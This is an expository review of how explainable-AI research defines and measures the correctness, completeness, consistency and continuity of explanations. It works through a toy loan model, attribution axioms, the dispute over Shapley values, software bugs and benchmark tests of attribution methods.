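# Correctness, completeness, consistency and continuity: measuring the content of explanations in explainable AI

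## What the four properties ask of an explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of complicated models intelligible to people. A bank's credit model may turn an application into a score through millions of arithmetic steps, and an XAI method condenses those steps into something a person can read, such as a list of the factors that counted or a short rule. An explanation lacks correctness if it names factors the model never used, and completeness if it leaves out many of those it did use. It lacks consistency if it comes out differently when someone runs the method again on the same application, and continuity if it changes completely when a trivial detail of the application changes. All four properties concern the content of an explanation rather than its layout or its appeal to the reader, and researchers can at least try to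 measure them without asking anyone's opinion.

### Models, methods and explanations

Here, a model is a function f, learned from data, that takes an input x and returns an output f(x), such as a score, a probability or a class. An explanation method takes the model, and usually one input, and returns an explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation broadly, as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. A local explanation accounts for one output, while a global explanation describes the whole model. Most methods are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a model that has already been trained, but some models, such as short decision trees, are readable enough to serve as their own explanation.

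A toy credit model, the loan example, makes the terms concrete. It has three yes/no features: A, the applicant has a steady income; B, the applicant has savings; C, the applicant has a long account history. The score is

score = 0.1 + 0.6 × [A or B] + 0.2 × [C],

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. The bank approves at 0.5 or above. Only four scores are possible:

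| | C holds | C does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| A or B (or both) holds | 0.9, approved | 0.7, approved |
| neither A nor B holds | 0.3, refused | 0.1, refused |

The applicant whose approval needs explaining has all three features and scores 0.9. Many explanation methods need a baseline, which is a reference input or a set of replacement values used to represent absent features. Here the baseline is an applicant with none of the three, who scores 0.1.

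The model is small but has two awkward traits. C changes the score but never the decision. A and B can substitute for each other, so the applicant still scores 0.9 after losing either savings or income, and drops to 0.3 only after losing both. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, warns that methods hiding one feature at a time can give unintuitive results on either-or conditions like this one.

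Nauta and colleagues found that the most common form of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For the applicant that means three numbers, one each for A, B and C. Three attribution methods come up again and again:

- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) queries the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple weighted sum to the answers, and reports the weights.
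- SHAP estimates Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect on the score over all orders of switching the features from baseline to actual value.
- Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks and other models with smooth scores, adds up the slope of the score with respect to each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

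A rule-based explanation consists of if-then conditions. The simplest kind is a single rule for a single case, such as "if A, approve". A rule's coverage is the share of all inputs to which it applies, and its precision is the share of those inputs for which the model gives the stated output. "If A, approve" applies to four of the eight possible applicants, and the model approves all four, so the rule has 50% coverage and 100% precision. A rule set combines several rules to describe more of the model.

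One can also train a surrogate, a simple model such as a rule list or small decision tree that imitates the model under study. Craven and Shavlik did this in the 1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, using an algorithm named TREPAN. It generates inputs, labels them using a trained neural network, and grows a decision tree from the labeled inputs. Surrogates are usually scored by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate's output matches the model's.

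### The four properties

The definitions come from Nauta and colleagues, who condensed earlier literature into twelve properties of a good explanation and called them the Co-12 because each property's name begins with "co".

**Correctness**, or "nothing but the truth", is how truthfully the explanation describes the model. It would be incorrect to tell the applicant that the loan was approved because of the long account history, since C alone leaves the score at 0.3 and the loan would have been approved without C. "You have a steady income, and that is enough" is correct. An explanation can also be partly incorrect, for instance if an attribution picks the right features but gets the sizes of their contributions wrong.

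**Completeness**, or "the whole truth", is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation accounts for. The sentence about steady income is correct but omits that savings alone would also have sufficed. In an image recognition example from Nauta and colleagues, an explanation that marks a single relevant pixel may be correct but is almost certainly incomplete, while one that marks the whole image is complete but probably wrong about how much each pixel matters. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) compares correctness to precision and completeness to recall, the standard pair of scores for a search engine or classifier. On that reading, correctness falls when the explanation includes causes the model did not use, and completeness falls when it omits causes the model did use.

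Completeness splits in two. Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which an explanation lays out the internal workings of the model. The printed formula of the loan model has it in full, and a surrogate tree that copies only the outputs may have none of it. Output-completeness is the extent to which the explanation accounts for the output, however the model arrived there. Researchers mostly measure the second, and completeness without a qualifier means that. Even then the answer depends on which output is at stake. The rule "approve if A or B, otherwise refuse" reproduces all eight decisions of the loan model and therefore has perfect fidelity, but it gives no hint of why one approved applicant scores 0.7 and another 0.9. (Work on attributions also uses the word in a narrower sense, the completeness axiom, by which the attributions must sum to the difference between the model's score for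 the input and for the baseline, here 0.8.)

**Consistency** means that identical cases should get identical explanations. The most obvious failure is randomness in the method. For example, a method might switch the applicant's features on in a random order, starting from the baseline, and credit each feature with the jump it causes. Whichever of A and B comes first gets credit for the whole 0.6 and the other gets none, so two runs on the same applicant and model can attribute the approval to income one time and savings the next. Consistency also includes implementation invariance, which means that two models that give the same output for every input should get the same explanations. If a programmer replaced the loan formula with a lookup table of its eight scores, every applicant would still get the same score, so the explanations should stay the same too.

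**Continuity** extends the idea to similar cases, so a small change to the input that barely changes the output should barely change the explanation. If the output changes sharply, a correct explanation has to change too. In a model with yes/no features, the smallest change is to flip one answer. An applicant with no savings who is otherwise identical to the first also scores 0.9, so their explanations should be similar. For images or continuous measurements, experimenters typically add a little noise and compare the explanations.

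The other eight Co-12 properties are contrastivity (whether the explanation distinguishes this outcome from others), covariate complexity (whether people understand its terms), compactness, composition, confidence, context, coherence with users' existing beliefs, and controllability by the user.

### Where the words came from

Researchers were arguing about these qualities well before the term XAI was current. In the 1990s, researchers in a small field tried to extract readable rules from trained neural networks, and in 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published a survey with four criteria for such rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) defines them. Fidelity is the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network agree. Accuracy is the percentage the rules classify correctly. Comprehensibility is measured by the number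 of rules and conditions. Consistency, in this early sense, means that rules extracted in different training sessions classify the test examples alike, so two quite different rule sets can count as consistent.

Zhou's main point was that the first two criteria, accuracy and fidelity, can conflict. When the network misclassifies a test example, the extracted rules lose accuracy if they copy the mistake and fidelity if they correct it. Which loss is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants a good, readable classifier can ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to know how the network works should ignore accuracy, and should not count it as a success when the rules are more accurate than the network, since such rules no longer describe it. Craven and Shavlik had already reported the two measures separately. Their results show why this matters, because the higher measure differed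 between the two tasks. In recognising promoters, which are regulatory stretches of DNA, the extracted tree was right on 87.6% of test examples but matched the network on only 85.7%. On heart-disease data, accuracy was 81.8% and fidelity was 94.1%.

The courtroom phrases entered explainable AI through research on users. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed two terms from formal logic to describe how they would vary the quality of explanations in an experiment with a music recommender. In logic, a deductive system is sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. By analogy, an explanation is less sound when it describes a simpler model than the one in use, and less complete when it describes only some of the model's reasoning. The experimenters treated the two properties separately because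 designers can choose them independently.

Another influential list of properties appeared in 2018, in a book chapter by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec. Some of its terms come from rule extraction. *Understanding the data*, a web page that summarises neural rule-extraction methods, already sorts them by the "expressive power" of their rules and the "translucency" of the method, and the 2018 list uses both terms. Christoph Molnar's online textbook restates the list in the chapter *Properties of Explanations*, where fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model's prediction, stability is how similar explanations are for similar instances, and representativeness is how many instances an explanation covers. Consistency is how similar explanations are across different models that were trained on the same task and make similar predictions. Molnar rightly finds consistency "somewhat tricky",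 since two models can reach the same predictions from different features (the Rashomon effect), and truthful explanations of them must then differ.

The largest inventory so far is the VXAI framework (for "evaluation of XAI") of Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*. It has seven properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Fidelity includes both correctness and completeness. Coverage means that the method supplies some explanation for every case, not how many cases a single rule applies to. Because of the Rashomon effect, the framework does not require different models to get the same explanation.

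The terms in *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) are easy to confuse with those of Nauta and colleagues. The paper, which proposes a standard data sheet for explanation methods, uses "stable" for what Nauta and colleagues call consistency, and "consistent" for a property that includes continuity.

| Source | Correctness | Completeness | Consistency | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
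| Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, as Zhou reports them | no term | fidelity (matching outputs) | consistency (matching classifications across training sessions) | no term |
| Kulesza and colleagues | soundness | completeness | no term | no term |
| Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, as restated in *Properties of Explanations* | no separate term | fidelity (closeness to the output); representativeness (cases covered) | partly stability; "consistency" compares different models | stability |
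| Sokol and Flach | soundness | completeness (how far the explanation carries over to other cases) | "stable" | "consistent", which also compares models and training runs |
| Nauta and colleagues | correctness | completeness | consistency | continuity |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | fidelity | fidelity | consistency | continuity |

Some of these differences are only in the labels, but the disagreement over fidelity is substantive. Sokol and Flach suggest measuring soundness, the truthfulness of an explanation, by comparing the outputs of the surrogate with those of the model. Nauta and colleagues classify the same comparison as a measure of output-completeness and insist that it does not measure correctness, since two procedures can give the same answers for different reasons. Their argument is the stronger one. A surrogate for a bank's model might match every decision on a test set by using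 the applicant's postcode while the model itself uses income, because the two are correlated in that town.

Dembinsky and colleagues have a practical reason for merging correctness and completeness: an explanation that omits key features misrepresents the model just as surely as one that adds irrelevant features, and experiments have trouble distinguishing the two faults. The distinction still seems worth keeping because the faults need different fixes. The incomplete explanation "if A, approve" needs an addition, but an applicant could safely act on it as it is, while the incorrect explanation "approved because of C" needs to be withdrawn.

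### Odd explanations and bad models

Correctness is a relation between an explanation and a model. It does not depend on whether the model is good or whether the explanation looks sensible to people. Most authors call this second quality plausibility, while Nauta and colleagues call it coherence.

Suppose a fault in the training data leads a credit model to add 0.6 points to every application submitted on a Tuesday. A correct attribution would rank "Tuesday" first and look absurd, while an incorrect one that ranked steady income first would look fine. A reviewer who judged by appearance would keep the incorrect one and miss the fault. An odd explanation may come from a bad model or a bad explanation method, and a reviewer can't tell which by inspection alone. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the four combinations of sound or flawed model with sound or flawed method, and a viewer who relies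 on visual plausibility reaches the right conclusion in only one of them. Tests with human judges run the same risk, because participants who rate explanations by how reasonable they look are partly rating the model.

Robnik-Šikonja holds that the correctness of an explanation is independent of the correctness of the prediction, but also says that, empirically, more accurate models give better explanations. The two statements are compatible if "correctness" is measured against the model and "better" against the true pattern in the data. If a model has learned a pattern poorly, its explanations will match that pattern poorly, even though they may describe the model faultlessly.

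### What researchers measure

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with some form of "explain" or "interpret" in the title, and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look convincing, though that share shrank over the period. Another measure of practice is that 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% ran a study with users. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the field of application. Most of the papers that measured something covered only one or two of the twelve properties. Seventy-three measured exactly one, often coherence, meaning plausibility.

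Researchers also paid uneven attention to the four content properties. In the wider set of 361 papers that Nauta and colleagues searched for evaluation techniques, about thirty removed features step by step to check an attribution. For consistency, they found only one quantitative technique, implementation invariance, and two papers that used it. They note that authors usually treat determinism as a design choice and discuss it in words, if at all.

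Dembinsky and colleagues, whose search ran to January 2025, instead counted original proposals for metrics, leaving out papers that merely apply an existing one. They reviewed 1,459 articles, kept 362 sources, and sorted the 400-odd metrics in them into 41 groups. Eighteen groups aim directly at fidelity in their broad sense, and three more do so in part. Twelve aim at plausibility, and coverage and consistency get two each. The reviewers caution that one strong metric can be worth more than many weak ones, and they suspect that coverage and consistency need fewer metrics because they are easier to quantify. Coverage does seem easy to quantify, since a method satisfies it by returning an explanation for every case. This is less clear for consistency, where someone still has to decide which models count as the same and how much two explanations may differ.

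The most popular group of metrics, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known right answer. That answer may come from artificial data built so that a well-trained model should rely on particular features, or from people who marked the parts of an image or text they consider relevant. When people supply the answer, as Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge, the score tends to reflect plausibility, because the model may not rely on the parts they marked. Few metrics in any group come with a threshold for a good explanation. The reviewers advise also scoring a random or naive explanation to see whether the method beats it.

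## Proofs: what a method can guarantee in advance

Some properties of an explanation can be proved from the definition of the method, without a metric or test data. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave up on experiments because, when an attribution did badly in a test, they could not tell whether the fault lay with the method, the model, or the unnatural inputs created by the test. Instead, they wrote down requirements, called axioms, that any attribution method should meet, and looked for a method that provably met them.

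### Attributions that add up

The completeness axiom fixes the total of the attributions. If x is the input, x′ the baseline and aᵢ the attribution of feature i, the axiom requires

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, meets this requirement. It sets

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the score with respect to feature i. At each small step along the line, the change in the score is the sum of the changes due to the separate features, so the steps together add up to the whole difference. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path.

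Shapley values meet the axiom for a simpler reason. Let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. With d features,

aᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the jump in the score when feature i joins S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Within any one order the jumps lead from the baseline score to the actual score, so they sum to the difference, and their averages do too.

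In the loan example, three features give six orders. C adds 0.2 in every order. A adds 0.6 in the three orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other three, where B adds the 0.6 instead. The Shapley values are therefore 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 = 0.9 − 0.1. Integrated gradients requires slopes, which yes/no features lack, but we can let the features take values between 0 and 1 and write [A or B] as a + b − ab. The slope with respect to a is then 0.6 × (1 − b), which averages 0.3 along the line, and integrated gradients gives the same three values.

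For the same model and applicant, these numbers change with the baseline. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who has savings but neither a steady income nor a long account history, and who scores 0.7. Only 0.2 remains to explain, and all of it goes to the account history, C. Income drops from 0.3 to zero because the comparison applicant's savings already contribute the full 0.6. Another common choice is to average over a population. If all eight possible applicants are equally likely, the average score is 0.65, and the Shapley values become 0.075 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.1 for C. The account history now ranks first, even though it cannot affect the decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard such results as equally valid answers to different comparison questions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting which question a study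 addresses.

Even with the baseline settled, attributions can add up to the correct total while the individual shares are wrong. Attributing 0.8 to C and nothing to A or B satisfies the completeness axiom but is plainly wrong. Shapley values are also easy to misread. An applicant told that steady income contributed 0.3 might expect losing the job to lower the score by 0.3, but the score would stay at 0.9. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that such problems extend to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity (for a model without interactions, each feature gets what it would get on its own), including SHAP and integrated gradients. For sufficiently rich classes of models, these attributions do not guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing at finding a change that would alter the outcome or at spotting features the model should not be using.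 The paper also proves that, even for very simple models, these methods lead to wrong inferences about changed inputs with significant probability.

### Same function, same explanation

Implementation invariance, the part of consistency that concerns equivalent models, can also be proved. Any method that uses only the model's outputs satisfies it automatically, including Shapley values and, apart from the randomness of its sample, LIME. Gradients also satisfy it, because they depend only on the function, however it is coded.

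The trouble comes with methods that hand credit back through a neural network layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues show this for two of them, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, using a pair of tiny networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. That output is 1 at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and 0 at the all-zero baseline. Integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 and −0.5 in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Both DeepLIFT pairs sum to 1, the difference in output from the baseline, so DeepLIFT satisfies the completeness axiom. It fails implementation invariance because its attributions differ between f and g.

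Another axiom requires a method to attribute zero to any feature on which the function does not depend. Such a feature has zero gradient, and switching it to its baseline value leaves the output unchanged, so integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline both satisfy the axiom. DeepLIFT violates it: a network that subtracts g from f outputs 0 whatever its inputs, yet DeepLIFT attributes −0.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. Shapley values are also no longer guaranteed to satisfy the axiom if the software infers absent features from the ones present. Suppose a bank's model ignores car ownership, but most car owners in its data have a steady income. Knowing that an applicant owns a car then raises the expected score, so car ownership receives a positive attribution.

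The opposite mistake is to give zero to a feature that matters. Raw gradients, the slopes at the input itself, do this when the score has levelled off. If a score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the slope at x = 2 is zero, even though x caused the entire rise. Similarly, when the loan score uses the formula a + b − ab, the slopes at the applicant's values are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C, so a raw gradient would credit the approval to account history alone.

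| Method | Completeness axiom | Implementation invariance | Zero for a feature without effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | yes | yes | yes with a fixed baseline; no if absent values are inferred |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes |
| Raw gradients | no | yes | yes |
| LIME | no | yes, apart from random sampling | not guaranteed |
| DeepLIFT | yes | no | no |

LIME fails the first test because it fits its weights to many altered inputs without requiring the weights to add up to the difference in scores. In a finite sample, a feature without effect can also get a small weight by chance.

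Two methods in the table satisfy every axiom but can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of zero for both features, and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value splits the output equally between the features, since it stays at zero unless both change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. The axioms can therefore be used to rule out methods, but not to determine which of the remaining ones describes the model correctly.

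### Reasons that settle the decision

A different kind of guarantee comes from logic. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no member can be dropped without losing that guarantee. (The literature calls it an abductive explanation. "Minimal" means that nothing in the set is superfluous, so one minimal reason can be longer than another.)

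For the loan applicant, {A} is a minimal sufficient reason because a steady income guarantees approval whatever the savings and account history. {B} is another. {A, C} also guarantees approval, but it isn't minimal because C is unnecessary. {C} alone doesn't guarantee approval, since an applicant with only a long account history scores 0.3. A feature that appears in no minimal sufficient reason is called irrelevant, so C is irrelevant to this approval. The only minimal set of features that would have to change to make a refusal possible is {A, B}. It is a theorem that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some minimal set of changes.

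A minimal sufficient reason, written as a rule, has 100% precision by construction, which is a strong form of correctness. However, the guarantee also covers combinations of feature values that may never occur. If every customer with a long account history also had savings, {C} would be enough for approval among real applicants, and C would no longer be irrelevant.

### The dispute over irrelevant features

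C is irrelevant to the approval, yet its Shapley value for the score is 0.2. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that an irrelevant feature should get zero and a relevant one should not, and show that exact Shapley values violate both requirements. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. In a decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the feature with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives a general construction with the same result.

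One reply is that the two sides are explaining different outputs. The 0.2 applies to the score, which C does raise, while the minimal sufficient reasons apply to the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) drew this distinction before the dispute began. In one of its examples, three features have Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10 for the score, although the third cannot change the decision. The values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0 when they are recalculated for the decision. Similarly, in the loan example, if approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, A and B get 0.5 each and C gets 0.

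That answers the loan example but not the many other examples from critics that explain a class directly. One model from Huang and Marques-Silva outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ both hold, or if x₃ holds and x₁ does not. For an input where x₁ and x₃ hold and x₂ does not, the output is 0. The values of x₁ and x₂ are enough to determine this output, and x₃ is irrelevant. Yet if absent features take each of their values with equal probability, the Shapley values are −1/4 for x₁, −3/8 for x₂ and +1/8 for x₃.

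The 1/8 arises because the calculation also includes inputs where x₁ does not hold, and for those inputs x₃ determines the output. This doesn't violate the zero axiom, because the function does depend on x₃, though not when x₁ has the value it has here. The 1/8 is reasonable if the reader wants to know the average influence of x₃ when other features might have been different, but misleading if the reader wants to know what determined this output. The critics do have a point about how the method was presented. They quote its early proponents, Štrumbelj and Kononenko, promising in 2010 that a feature with no influence "on the prediction" gets zero, and most readers would take that to mean the specific prediction being explained.

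In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva took two decision trees from the literature and counted the inputs for which some irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value, ignoring sign, than some relevant one. This happened for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7%) in a tree for diagnosing meningitis and 82 of 486 (about 17%) in a textbook tree that sorts fruit into ripe and unripe. In five other classifiers, built as decision diagrams from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. For one patient in the meningitis tree, the absence of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) was irrelevant but had a value of −0.143, while the absence of vomiting was relevant but had a value of 0.045. The problem is therefore not confined to contrived examples, but all these models are small and the calculations treat every combination of features as equally likely,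 so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a bank or hospital would meet it.

The critics also propose a repair in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), which keeps the Shapley formula but changes v. They set v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output, and to 0 otherwise. A feature then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. They also tested a milder change, which explains only whether the class stays the same. On six small decision trees, the ordinary SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 inputs per tree, while the tool with this change never did. The milder change carries no guarantee, however, because it does not help when a model has only two classes.

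Létoffé and colleagues count two numerical outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. This makes the choice between score and decision look like a matter of degree. If the bank treats score differences of up to 0.25 as negligible, C is irrelevant even to the score. If it tolerates only 0.1, the minimal sufficient reasons become {A, C} and {B, C}, so C is relevant again.

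Whatever v is chosen, Shapley values can still be identical for models with different decision rules. Suppose a second bank approves only applicants who have both a steady income and savings. For an applicant with all three features, the Shapley values are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the repaired version gives the same numbers. The attributions match even though the applicant could lose either income or savings and still be approved at the first bank, but not at the second. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make this point with a similar pair of models. They also construct a decision in which a feature has a Shapley value of zero although changing it alone would reverse the outcome. The repaired values would catch this second problem, but to distinguish the two banks the reader needs the reasons themselves, which are {A} and {B} at the first bank and {A, B} at the second.

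### One definition for three kinds of explanation

Attributions and logical reasons thus come with different guarantees, which makes them hard to compare. Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, look for a common standard. They consider only explanations of input-output behaviour, and divide correctness into soundness and completeness. An explanation method is sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if it can explain the model's outputs on any inputs. They formalise both properties for feature importance, rules and counterfactuals (what would have changed the output), and supply at least one metric for each property and each form of explanation.

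Their soundness is close to what Nauta and colleagues call correctness, but limited to behaviour an outsider could observe. A counterfactual such as "without income and savings, the bank would have refused" is sound because the loan model refuses an applicant who has only C. Their completeness, which Dembinsky and colleagues call coverage, is about whether every input gets an explanation rather than how much of one output the explanation accounts for. The rule "If A, approve" is sound but leaves the decisions for the four applicants without a steady income unexplained. Since the metrics give degrees of satisfaction, the framework can measure explanations that already exist, whereas the axioms constrain a method before anyone runs it.

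### From the definition to the software

A proof about Shapley values applies to exact Shapley values, which require the score for every subset of features. The loan model needs eight scores, and a model with twenty features needs over a million. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond twenty features. Tree-based models are an exception, because the TreeSHAP algorithm uses their structure to calculate exact values quickly. For other models, the usual tool is KernelSHAP, which evaluates a sample of subsets and fits the attributions to the results.

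KernelSHAP constrains its fit so that the attributions add up to the correct total, even when the sample is too small to get the individual shares right. Checking the sum therefore can't detect that error. The same check is useful for integrated gradients, where software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the difference in scores, and to add steps if the two don't match.

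A method's software can produce results that differ widely from what the method's definition specifies. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP tool's output with exact Shapley values on functions small enough for the exact values to be computed. The values essentially never matched, and even the order of the features almost never did.

A different problem with logical reasons is that they can take too long to compute. The repaired Shapley values of Létoffé and colleagues are NP-hard to compute even for some families of classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values have fast algorithms, so no known method handles all large cases in reasonable time. The trees and diagrams in the 2023 experiments had only six to nine features. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, still list scalability among the drawbacks of the logical approach,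 along with long explanations and the need for access to the model's internals. They build instead on methods that explain a sample of the model's behaviour. These methods don't need access to the internals, but a reason that holds throughout a sample may fail on an input outside it.

Programs that compute logical explanations can also have bugs. In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025), Huang, Marques-Silva and two co-authors examined PyXAI, a package that computes logical explanations for tree-based models. CRIL, the French laboratory that develops PyXAI, has since posted files with three of the paper's examples. One concerns a bug in a tie-breaking rule, and the other two concern contrastive explanations (minimal sets of changes that could alter a decision) for random forests and boosted trees.

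## Controlled tests: models with known reasoning and models with scrambled weights

Nobody knows exactly how a large trained model reaches its outputs, so proofs cannot settle whether a particular explanation of it is correct. Experimenters instead test explanation methods on models they have built or altered. They apply a method to a model whose workings they already know, plant a decisive feature in the training data, or scramble a trained model's weights and see whether the explanations change.

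### Explaining a transparent model

In a white-box check, the experimenter applies an explanation method to a readable model as if it were opaque, then compares the explanation with the model's actual reasoning. Dembinsky and colleagues found twelve papers that proposed such checks, using linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with hand-set weights. The loan model could also be used. If a method with access only to the model's outputs names income and account history as the features that matter, the experimenter can see from the formula that both do matter and that the method missed savings.

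Checking the sizes of attributions is harder, because the experimenter must first decide what the right sizes are. OpenXAI, a benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, takes the right sizes to be the coefficients of a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. A coefficient describes how strongly the model responds to a feature, whereas the feature's contribution for one applicant also depends on how far the applicant's value is from the baseline. If savings have the largest coefficient but this applicant's savings equal the baseline, the exact Shapley value for savings is zero, even though the coefficients rank savings first. Raw gradients always rank the features in the same order as the coefficients, since each gradient is the coefficient times a common factor. The comparison therefore favours gradients over methods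 that measure contributions, even when both are computed perfectly.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check one small behaviour at a time. They set the weights of small neural networks by hand to give each one a single known behaviour, and paired each network with artificial data. In one network, a feature cancels another, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In others, one feature changes the weight of another, a value of zero carries meaning, or the output is a logical "and" or "or". The team ran the common attribution methods on 1,000 test inputs per network, repeated everything five times, and measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the attributions and the correct values.

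On a plain weighted sum, no method had an error above 0.005. The harder networks separated them:

| Method | Cancellation | Changing weight | Meaningful zero | Logical "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
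| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

The cancellation result shows a real weakness in the gradient-based methods. When one feature cancels another in the hand-built network, the slopes inside the network drop to zero, and these methods assign no importance to either feature, although the right answer gives them opposite contributions. KernelSHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, so the gap between 0.352 and 0.010 on the "or" network must come mainly from the estimation and not from the definition.

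Some of the other errors depend on what Lee and colleagues chose as the right answer. They illustrate the changing weight with a credit model in which salary counts differently for young and old clients. If the weight is 1 for young clients and 3 for old ones, an old client with a salary of 2 scores 6. With a young client on zero salary as the baseline, their formula credits all 6 points to salary and none to age. Exact Shapley values are 4 for salary and 2 for age, which seems at least as reasonable, since a young client with the same salary would score only 2. Even exact Shapley values would therefore have an error in this test. The "meaningful zero" test has a similar flaw. It is supposed to catch methods that ignore a zero that matters, such as a heart rate of zero, but the formula compares each feature with a baseline of zero, so it gives every zero-valued feature an attribution of zero.

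Lee and colleagues had to use a different formula for "or", because removing one feature at a time, as they do elsewhere, would give income and savings no credit in the loan example. They divide the change in output equally among the features that would all have to switch to reverse the output. The result matches the Shapley values for the loan, but this formula is also a choice. A white-box check is most convincing when every reasonable definition gives the same answer, as it does for a feature that has no effect.

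One of the networks tests this with features that add the same amount to every class's score and so cannot affect the final probabilities. DeepLIFT should assign them zero importance, but the version in Captum, a widely used software library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place. When they applied both DeepLIFT and the normalisation to the scores before conversion into probabilities, the error fell to zero.

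Good results on hand-built networks carry over less well to other networks. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data, and the error of integrated gradients on the cancellation task fell from 0.175 to 0.060. They suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer slopes vanish. A method's error in a white-box check therefore depends partly on how the network does its task, and a bank's model may do it differently. A failure proves that the method can be wrong and shows under what conditions, but a pass doesn't establish that the method is right about the bank's model.

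### Planting the answer in the data

To test a method on a trained network, experimenters can control the data instead. They generate inputs in which one known feature determines the label, train a network until it predicts well, and check whether the explanation picks out that feature. In examples collected by Dembinsky and colleagues, the label depends on the petals of an artificial flower, a house-shaped pattern of links in a graph, or a trigger hidden in an otherwise normal input. The usual scores are the share of the attribution that falls on the known feature, or how often the highest attribution falls there.

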